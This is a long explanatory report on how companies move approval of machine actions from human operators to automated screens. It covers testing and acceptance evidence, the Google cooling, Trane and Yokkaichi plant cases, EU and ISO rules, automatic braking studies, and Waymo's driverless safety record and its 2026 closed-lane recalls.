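| Fault injection | Whether the screen detects a chosen fault and reaches its fallback | How often faults occur, and the effect of faults nobody thought of |
| Staged trial | How people and the machine behave when the screen decides | The rate of rare failures |

In shadow mode, the screen receives live proposals and records its decisions, but the operator's answers still control the machine, so the trial adds no risk. In 60 working days, the robot cell would produce 36,000 proposals, enough to measure the false-block rate precisely. Only three or four of them would be unsafe, too few to give a useful estimate of the catch rate.

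When the operator refuses a path that the screen would have passed, the arm never moves, so nobody learns whether the path was safe. It is easier to examine cases where the operator approves a path that the screen would have blocked, because the arm carries it out, though a harmless outcome may have been luck. A different decision would also have changed what came next. If the screen had slowed the arm, for example, the technician might have reached in sooner and the planner would have proposed a different next movement.

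Reviewing only the disagreements would also hide the cases that the operator and the screen both miss. In the 400-case comparison, the engineer would examine 64 proposals and never see the 12 that both missed. Reviewing a random sample of agreements helps a little, but joint misses are so rare in live work that planted cases are a better way to find them.

Engineers can use simulation to estimate the missing outcomes by replaying a recorded situation twice, once with the action blocked and once with it allowed. According to Salako and Muhammad, Terrosi and colleagues recorded simulated runs of a controller without its safety monitor, then replayed them with the monitor on, because an intervention can change or prevent the accident. Schwall and colleagues modelled what self-driving cars on public roads would have done without an intervention and how other road users might have responded.

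A simulated arm may stop sooner than the real one, or a simulated technician may always walk at a steady pace. The engineer should repeat some of the simulated cases on the real machine, with a dummy in place of the technician. If the simulated arm stops in 15 cm and the real one takes 20 cm (invented figures), any simulated near miss within 5 cm could be a collision on the real machine. The UN's new rules for driverless cars require manufacturers to show that their simulations, track tests and road tests are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

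Fault injection means creating a fault on purpose to see how the screen responds, as Huang and colleagues did with their robot monitor. An engineer might freeze the camera image or delay a message. It is particularly useful for finding faults that defeat several checks at once, such as the false thermometer reading in the earlier reactor example. The test should start in simulation or with the hazardous equipment disconnected, because the fallback may not work.

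In a staged trial, the screen's decisions take effect, but only where a mistake would do little harm. The robot cell might begin at low speed with light parts and nobody within reach. The engineer can then see how people adapt, such as whether technicians start leaning into the cell because they trust the screen to stop the arm. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, which Bishop and colleagues developed for self-driving cars. It limits early use to what the existing evidence can support for a set period, then allows more as evidence of safe operation builds up. Each stage has to be long enough to justify the next, and a month without an injury proves little if there were also none in the previous year, when the operator approved the actions.

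### Counting false blocks, delays and unsafe fallbacks

The 20,000 proposals in the operator's test included 19,600 safe ones. Suppose the operator refused 1% of the safe proposals and the screen blocked 3% (these rates are invented). At 600 proposals a day, the operator would wrongly refuse about 6 and the screen would wrongly block about 18.

The 12 extra false blocks take an hour a day if the planner and a technician need five minutes to sort out each one. Removing a 20-second approval from 600 proposals saves 3 hours 20 minutes, so the screen saves 2 hours 20 minutes overall. The engineer should report the longest delays as well as this total, because a five-minute stop can hold up other machines.

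Blocking an action can also create a hazard. Liu, Wang and colleagues note that a self-driving car that brakes hard to avoid one danger may cause the car behind to run into it. They also cite the Cruise robotaxi that hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, stopped, and then dragged the person about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback.

In the robot cell, the technician refuses a path before the arm moves, but a screen that keeps checking can also stop the arm halfway, perhaps while it holds a heavy part over the bench. Suppose the engineer finds that 6 of the screen's 960 blocks in the test left the arm in a dangerous position, which a test that recorded only the screen's decisions would have missed. If false blocks leave the arm in danger as often as correct ones, 18 false blocks a day would produce about 28 dangerous stops a year. The planner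 makes only 15 unsafe proposals a year, so the screen could create more hazards than it removes.

### The acceptance file

All this evidence has to support a decision about one machine. UL 4600, a US standard for vehicles and other products that work without human supervision, organises such evidence as a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. The argument gives the reasons why the evidence supports the claim. For example, catching 450 unsafe proposals supports a claim about the robot cell only if those proposals resemble the unsafe ones its planner actually makes.

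Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* stresses that UL 4600 concentrates on the quality of the safety argument and "is not a test." A company can therefore follow the standard's structure and still set too weak a target. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* says the requirements are necessary but possibly not sufficient, and that design teams should add hazards missing from its lists.

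Safety cases are also becoming a legal requirement for driverless cars. On 24 June 2026, a vehicle-standards forum adopted UN rules that rely on them, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. For other machines, the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* offers reusable patterns for the safety argument and a process for producing the evidence.

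For a screen, the safety case can take the form of an acceptance file that contains:

- the claim, naming the machine, the actions the screen may decide, the operating envelope and the versions of the planner and screen
- the definition of an unsafe action and the required results for each level of severity, with proof that the company fixed both before the test
- the source of every test case, who labelled it and where the reviewers disagreed
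- the paired results for each level of severity, with confidence intervals and a description of every unsafe action the screen missed
- false blocks, escalations, the longest delays and what happened after each fallback
- the results of fault injection, and a list of everything the screen shares with the planner, the operator's display and the interlocks
- a hazard log, which UL 4600 also requires, including hazards the screen doesn't cover and who deals with them
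- the owner's name, the signature of a reviewer who didn't build the screen, an expiry date and the changes that would cancel the approval

Hsu and colleagues propose similar records for software agents in banks. Under their proposal, an agent that fails one minimum safety requirement cannot be accepted, even if its average performance is high. By that rule, the screen in the 400-case comparison would be unacceptable for work with someone within reach, despite its better overall catch rate. They also distinguish claims that a company merely asserts from those it has tested in its own environment and those a qualified outsider has tested.

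Under their scheme, a change to the model, its tools or its controls can cancel or narrow the claim. In the robot cell, a new gripper might require the engineer to repeat only the load and reach tests. A new planner would require a fresh comparison, because it may make mistakes that are new to both the technicians and the screen.

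## Withdrawing approval in factories, process plants and robot workplaces

Once a screen has passed its tests, the company can hand approvals over to it in stages. This lets the company find problems while an operator is still checking, and go back a stage when one appears. The table describes four stages for the optimiser that adjusts a reactor's temperature.

| Stage | What the operator does | Evidence needed to enter it | Reasons to go back |
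|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Reads the recommendation and types in the setting | Simulated runs that stay within the plant's limits | Operators keep refusing recommendations for good reasons |
| Action on approval | Clicks to accept, and the software makes the change | Tests showing that the software makes exactly the change on the display | The reactor receives a different setting from the approved one |
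| Action within limits, with a veto | Can stop a change during a set time | A complete acceptance file and a fallback tested on the plant | The screen passes an unsafe change, or operators miss planted ones |
| Action with people handling exceptions | Decides only the escalated changes | Few justified vetoes, and operators who can still run the reactor by hand | Escalations rise sharply, sensors disagree or the optimiser changes |

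Each type of action moves through the stages separately. For example, small temperature changes might reach the fourth stage while restarting the reactor after an emergency shutdown stays at the second permanently.

Suppose operators veto 20 of 2,000 temperature changes in the third stage, and two engineers later judge that 6 of those vetoes were right (invented figures). The screen had passed all 20, so it wrongly passed at least 6, and the company should find out why before it removes the veto. A month without vetoes is also weak evidence that the screen is reliable, because the operators may have stopped looking, so the planted proposals described earlier have to continue during this stage.

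### Deciding when to go back

Before a company withdraws operator approval, it should write down what would make it restore that approval, because later it will be reluctant to give up the time it has saved. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, give similar advice in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies from five other countries. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies recommend that plants set performance and safety thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI.

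Accidents and interlock trips are too rare to make a good threshold on their own. Suppose the reactor's interlock trips twice a year on average while operators approve changes, and the company decides to restore approval if it trips twice in one month (invented figures). If withdrawing approval has no effect on the trip rate, two trips will still occur by chance in about 1.2% of months, which gives a 14% chance each year of restoring approval needlessly. If withdrawing approval raises the rate to eight trips a year, two trips will occur in only 14% of months, so the company will take about seven months on average to react.

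A single unexplained trip should therefore be enough to suspend the optimiser's control until someone has found the cause. To detect a gradual decline, the engineer can track daily figures, such as how many proposals the screen blocks and how close the reactor comes to its limits. A fall in the number of blocks can be as worrying as a rise. If the screen normally blocks five proposals a day and then blocks none for a week, a failed sensor may be making every proposal look safe.

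The company also has to keep enough trained staff available to return to operator approval. If the technician at the robot cell has moved to another job, nobody will be there to answer the cell's 600 proposals a day, and the manager will be tempted to leave the automated screen running.

### Google's data centres

Google's cooling systems are a well-documented early case of operators giving up approval. Pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove the heat that servers produce. Google began using machine learning on this equipment in about 2014, and its AI company DeepMind later joined the work. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted energy efficiency. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the software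 could test whether a recommendation would take the data centre outside its operating limits.

At this stage the software only made recommendations, and data-centre managers decided whether to apply each one, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

In a test on a live data centre, the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40%. Evans and Gao say this amounts to a 15% cut in overhead, the energy a data centre uses beyond what its computing equipment needs. A hypothetical site with 12% overhead would drop to about 10%. Their published evidence is a chart of one typical day, on which efficiency improved when staff switched the recommendations on and worsened when they switched them off.

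The operators then asked for the change themselves. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they told the developers that applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The later system chose a new set of actions every five minutes, 288 times a day. If an operator needed two minutes (an invented figure) to check and enter each set, the work would take 9.6 hours a day.

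In 2018 Google announced that the AI was now controlling the cooling directly at several data centres. The AI, running in the cloud, discarded actions whose effects it couldn't predict with confidence. It checked the rest against safety limits the operators had defined, then sent the best one to the data centre. The local control system there checked that action again, against its own limits, before carrying it out.

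Once the AI was in control, software monitored the cooling continuously and put it into a neutral state if the AI broke a safety limit. Conventional rules could take over from the AI gradually, so that the equipment didn't change abruptly. Operators could also end AI control whenever they chose.

The second check protects against an error in the cloud software or a corrupted message because the local system applies its own limits. It protects less if both checks rely on the same faulty thermometer, as in the earlier reactor example.

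Efficiency was 12% better than the historical level when direct control began and about 30% better nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more data. They also say that Google kept the AI within a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings for safety and reliability. Subtracting 30% from 40% doesn't show how much saving Google gave up, because the 40% is a reduction in cooling energy at one site and the 30% is a change in energy per unit of cooling, compared with past performance.

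Gamble and Gao report that the system operated safely, but they give no numbers to support this, such as how often the local check rejected an action, the conventional rules took over or operators switched the AI off. Without those counts, nobody outside Google can tell whether the automated checks caught more bad actions than the operators had.

### Cooling two buildings with Trane

DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane published much more about a later project. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how software controlled the chillers at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In reinforcement learning, software learns which actions bring the best results over time, which here meant the lowest energy use.

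Each site alternated daily between the AI and Trane's existing rule-based controller for three months. The comparison excluded the first two hours after every changeover and included only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. Cooling used 9% less energy under the AI at the university and 13% less at the other building. This comparison is fairer than Google's, which was with its own past performance, and Trane's engineers had tuned the old controller before the test.

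The AI had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on what the sensors would read afterwards. Software can enforce a limit on an action exactly, by never sending a setting outside it. A limit on a later reading depends on a prediction, so Luo and colleagues added a margin for uncertainty. They trained several neural networks on the same data and measured how far their predictions differed. An action passed if:

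average prediction + α × spread of the predictions ≤ limit

Suppose the networks predict an average water temperature of 7.0 °C with a spread of 0.3 °C, the limit is 7.5 °C and the engineer sets α to 2 (invented figures). The software calculates 7.0 + 2 × 0.3 = 7.6 °C, which is above the limit, so it rejects the action even though the average is within it. When no action passes, the AI returns control to the old controller, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

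Luo and colleagues found that the AI kept sensor readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. Both sometimes broke the limits, in some cases because they were too tight. The limits were meant to keep the occupants comfortable as well as protect the equipment, so breaking one wasn't necessarily dangerous.

Writing down the limits was difficult. A building manager could easily tell from looking at a situation whether something was wrong, but had never needed to list every limit in advance in mathematical form. Some combinations of limits ruled out every action. A company that replaces an approving operator with a screen will probably have the same trouble.

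The past records also contained many settings that the old controller had repeated for months, so the networks learned to predict energy use without using the settings. Their average error was still low. Luo and colleagues exposed the fault by changing one setting at a time, such as raising a chiller's target temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit, and checking whether the prediction changed as an engineer would expect. The same test would be useful for any screen trained on years of routine approvals.

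The 2026 survey treats the two buildings as field experiments rather than evidence of a lasting, widespread deployment. It also does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning without a public first-hand source. But Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe their learning method as similar to the one in the data centres. For decisions about approval, the limits and fallbacks around the method matter more than whether it is called reinforcement learning.

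### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, AI took over a job that operators had been doing by hand. A distillation column there separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The liquid in the column has to stay at a steady level, but changes in the weather disturb it. The plant's conventional automation couldn't keep the level steady, so operators often had to adjust two valves themselves.

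Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, began a project in 2020 with the plant's owner at the time, JSR. *"A world's first" is now routine*, Yokogawa's account of the project, describes three steps. The AI first learned on a simulator. Operators then entered the valve settings it suggested while engineers refined the AI. Finally, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI moved the valves directly.

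Like Google, the companies appear to have gone straight from advice to direct control. Neither account describes a period when operators approved each action or had a limited time to veto it.

During the 35 days, operators telephoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The calls suggest that they weren't sure they had the authority to stop it. Before the first day of direct control, a plant should make clear that an operator who suspects a hazard can stop the AI first and explain afterwards.

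An improved version took over in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown. ENEOS Materials, which now owns the plant, formally adopted it about a year later (Yokogawa, 2023), and its use has since become routine. The companies report that it uses 40% less steam than operators previously used to keep the liquid level steady. That saving applies only to this task, not to the whole plant.

Yokogawa (2022) stated that the 35-day test confirmed the AI could be used safely in a real plant. One employee put the AI's reliability at 100%, but Yokogawa's account includes no count of incidents, alarms or interventions. Even if nothing hazardous happened, the rule of three used earlier for tests without a miss supports only the claim that hazardous events occur less than about once every 12 days. A full year without one would support a rate below about once every four months. The plant's separate safety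 equipment and the staff's ability to switch the AI off are better reasons for confidence.

### What the companies measured

The companies that built or used these systems produced all the results themselves.

| Case | Reported benefit | Published safety results |
|---|---|---|
| Google, advice only | 40% less cooling energy | None |
| Google, direct control | About 30% better cooling efficiency | None, only a list of safeguards |
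| Two buildings with Trane | 9% and 13% less energy | How often the AI and the old controller kept to the limits |
| Yokkaichi | 40% less steam | None |

None of the four accounts reports an injury or a dangerous failure. They also don't compare the share of unsafe actions caught before and after operators gave up approval, which an engineer would need to know. Three of the four cases involve cooling, where a bad action usually takes minutes to do damage and a conventional controller can take over. These three cases are poor evidence that operators can safely give up approval of a robot arm that can injure someone in half a second.

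More recent examples leave the same gap. The AI agent that ran a chemical analyser within approved limits in 2026 worked for hours without a message from the researcher, but its checks were never tested on a dangerous experiment. Amazon announced in 2025 that a new AI model for routing its warehouse robots would cut their travel time by 10%. That figure measures efficiency rather than injuries, and the robots already didn't need a person to approve each trip.

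Larry Layne, a researcher at the US workplace safety institute NIOSH, identified 41 deaths involving robots at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. In 78% of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. It isn't clear from these totals how many of those movements an approving operator would have stopped, but they do show that maintenance workers are at risk when a robot can move without approval. A worker inside the robot's cell may have relied on the arm staying still until an operator approved its next movement. If the company removes that approval step, it needs another way to keep the arm still, such as a lock on the power switch.

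### Operators who no longer practise

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating most of a job can make the rest harder. The operator has to watch for failures and take over when one occurs, but loses the skill to do this because they no longer run the plant. They also need more skill than before, because the remaining failures are the ones the automation couldn't handle.

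Bainbridge also pointed out that an operator needs time to understand what a plant is doing before taking control of it. Operators who ran plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has been handling only exceptions gets no such preparation when an alarm sounds. The fallback should therefore hold the plant steady long enough for the operator to catch up.

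Recent evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Doctors working without AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of examinations before it was introduced and in 22% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall. The result also may not apply to process plants, because entering a reactor's settings is a different skill from examining a bowel.

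CISA and ASD's ACSC list the loss of manual skills among the risks of AI in plants. They also say one benefit of keeping people involved is that operators get practice making decisions.

Staff at Yokkaichi say they can stop the AI and return to normal operation, which used to mean that operators moved the two valves by hand. Each year that the AI runs well, fewer operators will have done this recently, and they will get worse at it even though the written fallback still depends on them.

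Regular practice need not reduce the steam saving much. Suppose the plant has five crews, and each runs the column by hand for one of the month's 90 shifts (invented figures). Manual control would then cover 5 ÷ 90 = 5.6% of the time, and the average steam saving would fall from 40% to about 38%. These shifts would also let the plant compare the AI with the operators again, as the alternating days did in the two buildings. Practice for dangerous situations has to take place on a simulator. Going by the estimates quoted earlier, one drill a year may not be enough.

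### The rules for machinery and plants

European law doesn't generally require a person to approve every action of a machine. But the rules for AI in machinery have changed recently, and some parts are still unwritten.

A new Machinery Regulation replaces the EU's machinery directive from 20 January 2027. It covers software and autonomous systems, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks. A camera system that detects people near a robot could therefore have come under both this regulation and the EU's AI Act.

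To avoid the overlap, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery into a part of the AI Act where most of the requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Commission now has to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers must meet the regulation's general health and safety requirements. EUROGIP reports that the harmonised standards to help them do this for AI aren't available yet.

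Human oversight, which the AI Act sets out in European Commission's *Article 14*, is one of the requirements that no longer apply directly to machinery. People must be able to understand a high-risk system's limits, monitor it, override it and stop it in a safe state. They must also stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. The article requires human confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where two people must normally verify a match. A company can therefore stop requiring operators to approve a machine's actions and still comply, if someone can watch the machine and stop it.

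Article 14 still applies directly to some plants. Its start date is now 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The start date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts, which remain under the Act's own requirements.

The amendment also narrows the meaning of a safety component. Software that only optimises performance doesn't count unless its failure would endanger people's health and safety, so an optimiser that saves steam may fall outside the definition. A learned screen that decides whether a robot arm may move near a technician is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. A company that replaces the technician's approval with such a screen can bring its software under rules that didn't apply to the planner alone. A fixed distance limit written by an engineer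 probably isn't an AI system under the Act.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, whose 2025 edition includes the separation formula described earlier. The standard focuses on guarding the robot and limiting its movement, and an arm in automatic operation doesn't need an operator to approve each path. Removing operator approval can still raise the level that the cell's safety controls have to meet, as explained earlier.

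In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC are more cautious than EU law about letting AI control equipment directly. They advise plants to limit AI's active control without a person involved, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They suggest bringing a person back into the decision when a safety threshold is crossed or in response to a reading from a different sensor. They also want companies to test an AI system away from the working plant first and to have a way of returning to conventional automation or manual control.

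They also conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. This advice isn't legally binding, but it is a reason for a plant not to use a language model to screen and approve changes to a reactor. An engineer could still ask a language model to suggest limits, then check them by hand and program them into a conventional controller.

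## Withdrawing approval in self-driving vehicles

Ordinary cars provide the clearest comparison between systems that warn a person to act and systems that act automatically. A forward collision warning sounds when a car is closing too fast on the one ahead, and leaves the braking to the driver. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond in time. Both systems detect the same danger, so comparing their crash records gives an idea of how much protection is lost by waiting for a person.

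### Warning the driver or braking at once

Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, published the best-known comparison in 2017. She used police-reported crashes from 22 states and mostly compared cars of the same model with and without the optional equipment. Low-speed automatic braking was standard on the Volvos in her study, so she compared those with similar cars from other makers. The table shows how much less often the equipped cars ran into the vehicle ahead.

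| Equipment | All such crashes | Crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Warning alone | 27% fewer | 20% fewer |
| Low-speed automatic braking | 43% fewer | 45% fewer |
| Warning and automatic braking | 50% fewer | 56% fewer |

Where cars with neither system would have 100 crashes, cars with the warning alone would have 73, and cars with the warning and automatic braking would have 50. On these figures, automatic braking prevents about a third of the crashes that still happen when drivers only get a warning. For crashes with injuries, it prevents 45%. These are rough estimates, because the two groups of cars were not all the same models and people who pay extra for safety equipment may drive more carefully.

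A larger study in 2022 found a wider gap. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers pool data with the US government, reported 16% fewer of these crashes with a warning alone and 49% fewer with both a warning and automatic braking. Its 2025 update, which covered 98 million vehicles, found that the reduction with automatic braking rose from 46% for cars of model years 2015–2017 to 52% for those of 2021–2023.

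Automatic braking can also cause crashes. In Cicchino's study, cars with both systems were 20% more likely to be hit from behind, perhaps because they braked more suddenly than the driver behind expected. If cars without the systems hit the vehicle ahead as often as they are hit from behind, 100 crashes of each kind become 50 and 120, so the total still falls by 15%. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, widened an investigation into nearly 3 million Hondas after drivers complained that their cars had braked with nothing in the way.

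NHTSA's 2024 automatic braking rule includes tests for both failing to brake and braking unnecessarily. As issued, it requires new cars from September 2029 to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. They must also drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking hard, so a carmaker can't pass by making the system brake at every doubtful reading.

These results support letting a car act without a person when it is close to an object and the driver has a second or two to respond. They are much weaker evidence about whether a car should enter a coned-off lane or pass a stopped bus. Emergency braking also leaves everything else to the driver, and a driverless taxi doesn't have one.

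### Taking out the safety driver

A safety driver sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car, watches the road and takes over if the car makes a mistake. Safety drivers, such as Uber's operator in Tempe, don't approve individual actions. When a company removes them, it loses a continuous check on the car's driving, and human help then comes mainly from remote staff who answer the car's requests.

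Waymo removed its safety drivers one area and one type of road at a time. In 2017 it announced that it was running cars on public roads near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat, and in 2020 it opened driverless rides there to the public. Employees began taking driverless freeway rides in Phoenix in early 2024, and the public could take them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area from November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo now provides more than half a million trips a week.

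Tesla started carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. It began offering some rides without the employee in January 2026. The number of autonomous Teslas registered in Texas then rose from 42 in May to more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Registration doesn't show how many of those cars carry passengers on a given day. A fleet that grows this fast can encounter more unusual situations in a week than it did in its first months, so a good early record is weak evidence of how the larger fleet will perform.

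Motional, whose remote agents can approve a stopped car's plan, removed its safety drivers in Las Vegas on 2 December 2026. It had offered rides there through Uber since March with a person at the wheel. The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis* reported that the cars are limited to the downtown district, designated pick-up points on the Strip, and certain shopping and entertainment areas. When a Motional car asks for approval, the remote agent is now the only person who can refuse the plan before the car moves.

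Companies sometimes put a person back in the vehicle after removing one. Aurora began driverless truck deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks, the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, asked for an observer in the driver's seat because it had concerns about prototype parts, and Aurora agreed. Aurora said the observer wasn't needed to drive the truck safely. Paccar's request shows that the company that builds the automation doesn't always decide alone when a person can leave.

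### What the crash comparisons measure

The most detailed published comparison of driverless cars and human drivers comes from Waymo's own staff. In *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) examined 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. They used the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA to calculate Waymo's crash rate, then compared it with that of human drivers in the same cities, on similar roads and in similar vehicles.

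Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with reported injuries. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at junctions, where the injury crash rate was 96% lower (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types showed a statistically significant increase.

Waymo also worked with the insurer Swiss Re on a study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles. The study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. There were two injury claims, compared with an expected 26. With so few claims, the true reduction in injury claims could reasonably be anywhere from about 72% to 99%, even if the expected figure is exactly right.

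Waymo has since published results for longer distances. Its figures to September 2025 covered 127 million miles and showed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries. By September 2026 the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The percentage doesn't show how many crashes it is based on, and serious crashes are so rare that a few more could change it noticeably.

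Critics object that Waymo employees wrote or helped to write the main studies and that Waymo supplies the mileage. Outsiders can check the crash counts against the reports to NHTSA, but can't independently count the miles. Part of Waymo's advantage could also come from having newer cars, since many human drivers are in older cars without automatic braking. The Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with newer human-driven cars, and still found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo.

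Another adjustment has a larger effect. People don't report every injury crash to the police, so researchers raise the human crash rate to account for the missing ones. NHTSA estimates that 32% go unreported. Suppose a company finds 80% fewer injury crashes after this adjustment. Without it, the human rate would be 68% as high, and the reduction would be 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.68 = 71%. The company's cars would still look safer than human drivers, but the 80% figure depends partly on how well the estimate fits the cities where the cars operate.

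Kusano and colleagues also measured the whole service, including its remote assistance. If a remote agent prevented a crash by keeping a car out of a dangerous junction, that improved the car's record. To find out how much remote agents contribute, Waymo would have to compare cars that receive their answers with cars that handle the same situations alone.

Tesla claims on its website that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries since the Austin launch, according to Texas Public Radio. Nobody can compare this with the injury rate of human drivers without knowing how many miles the taxis have driven. The word "caused" also excludes injuries in crashes that Tesla attributes to someone else, whereas Kusano and colleagues counted crashes regardless of who was to blame.

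### Rare situations behind a good average

A low average crash rate can hide a serious fault in how the cars handle a rare situation. As an invented example, suppose human drivers would have 400 injury crashes over 100 million miles and a driverless fleet has 80, a reduction of 80%. Over that distance, the fleet encounters 1,000 closed lanes and crashes in 10 of them, or 1 in 100, while human drivers would crash in 1 in 10,000.

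The fleet is then 100 times as dangerous as human drivers at closed lanes. But if it handled closed lanes as well as people do, its total would fall only from 80 crashes to about 70, and the reduction would rise from 80% to 82%. Someone reading the overall result couldn't tell the two fleets apart, even though a road worker behind the cones would be much safer with the second.

Crash statistics also leave out mistakes that don't cause a crash. A car that speeds through an empty construction zone without hitting anything adds only crash-free miles to its record. For a screen, the engineer needs to count unsafe actions, whatever their outcome, and divide that count by the number of times the situation arose.

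Floods exposed one such fault in 2026. On faster roads, a Waymo car might detect a flooded lane and slow down but fail to stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Floodwater washed one of the company's cars off a road in San Antonio. A test that measured only whether the car detected flooding would have missed the fault.

Another fault appeared in May, when a Waymo car correctly stopped at a police officer's hand signal but crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the way ahead looked clear, the car drove on without permission and collided with a vehicle that had been out of sight, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. The software hadn't kept the order to stop in force while the officer was hidden. A permission to move should expire when conditions change, but an order to stop should last until someone cancels it or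 the car has good evidence that it no longer applies.

Reports of cars passing stopped school buses have also continued. In November NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's 2025 software update had failed, because most of the violations under review came after the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### The closed freeway lanes of 2026

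Waymo's freeway service shows how repeated repairs can fail to fix a problem that arises in a rare situation. The dates in the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account of the first recall, and from press reports and official statements about the later events.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
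| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricted freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Freeway driving began to resume with updated software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars entered closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo changed its operating limits to reduce encounters with closed lanes |
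| 9 November | Three more cars entered a closed lane |
| 11 November | California barred driverless Waymo cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market |
| 19 November | Waymo filed another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo had already limited freeway driving in response to the April failures, until it improved its awareness of closures and its response to them. About four weeks after the last Phoenix incident, its cars were driving between cones in the Bay Area. Waymo said the possible reasons were that its software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

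Those two faults need different fixes. If the car doesn't recognise the zone, it needs better detection or a warning from another source, such as a database of planned closures. If it recognises the zone but swerves into it to avoid a slow lorry, its planner is weighing the dangers wrongly. A screen with independent information about the closure could stop the car from entering the zone in either case.

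In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade said that his car sped up among construction signs in May and that police chased it. It eventually left the highway and entered a residential area. This is one passenger's account, but the recall covered thousands of cars, which shows that the problem went well beyond one trip.

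The June remedy improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that had already entered a zone. During an illustrative ten-second wait for an answer, a car travels about 246 metres at 55 mph and 112 metres at 25 mph. Slowing down therefore gives a remote agent more chance to help, but the agent can't prevent the car from entering a zone if the request for help is sent only after it is inside.

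The escalation rules described earlier protect people only when the software detects that it is uncertain, so a car that confidently mistakes a closed lane for an open one won't ask for help. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) also points out that remote help isn't always enough for sudden changes on fast roads.

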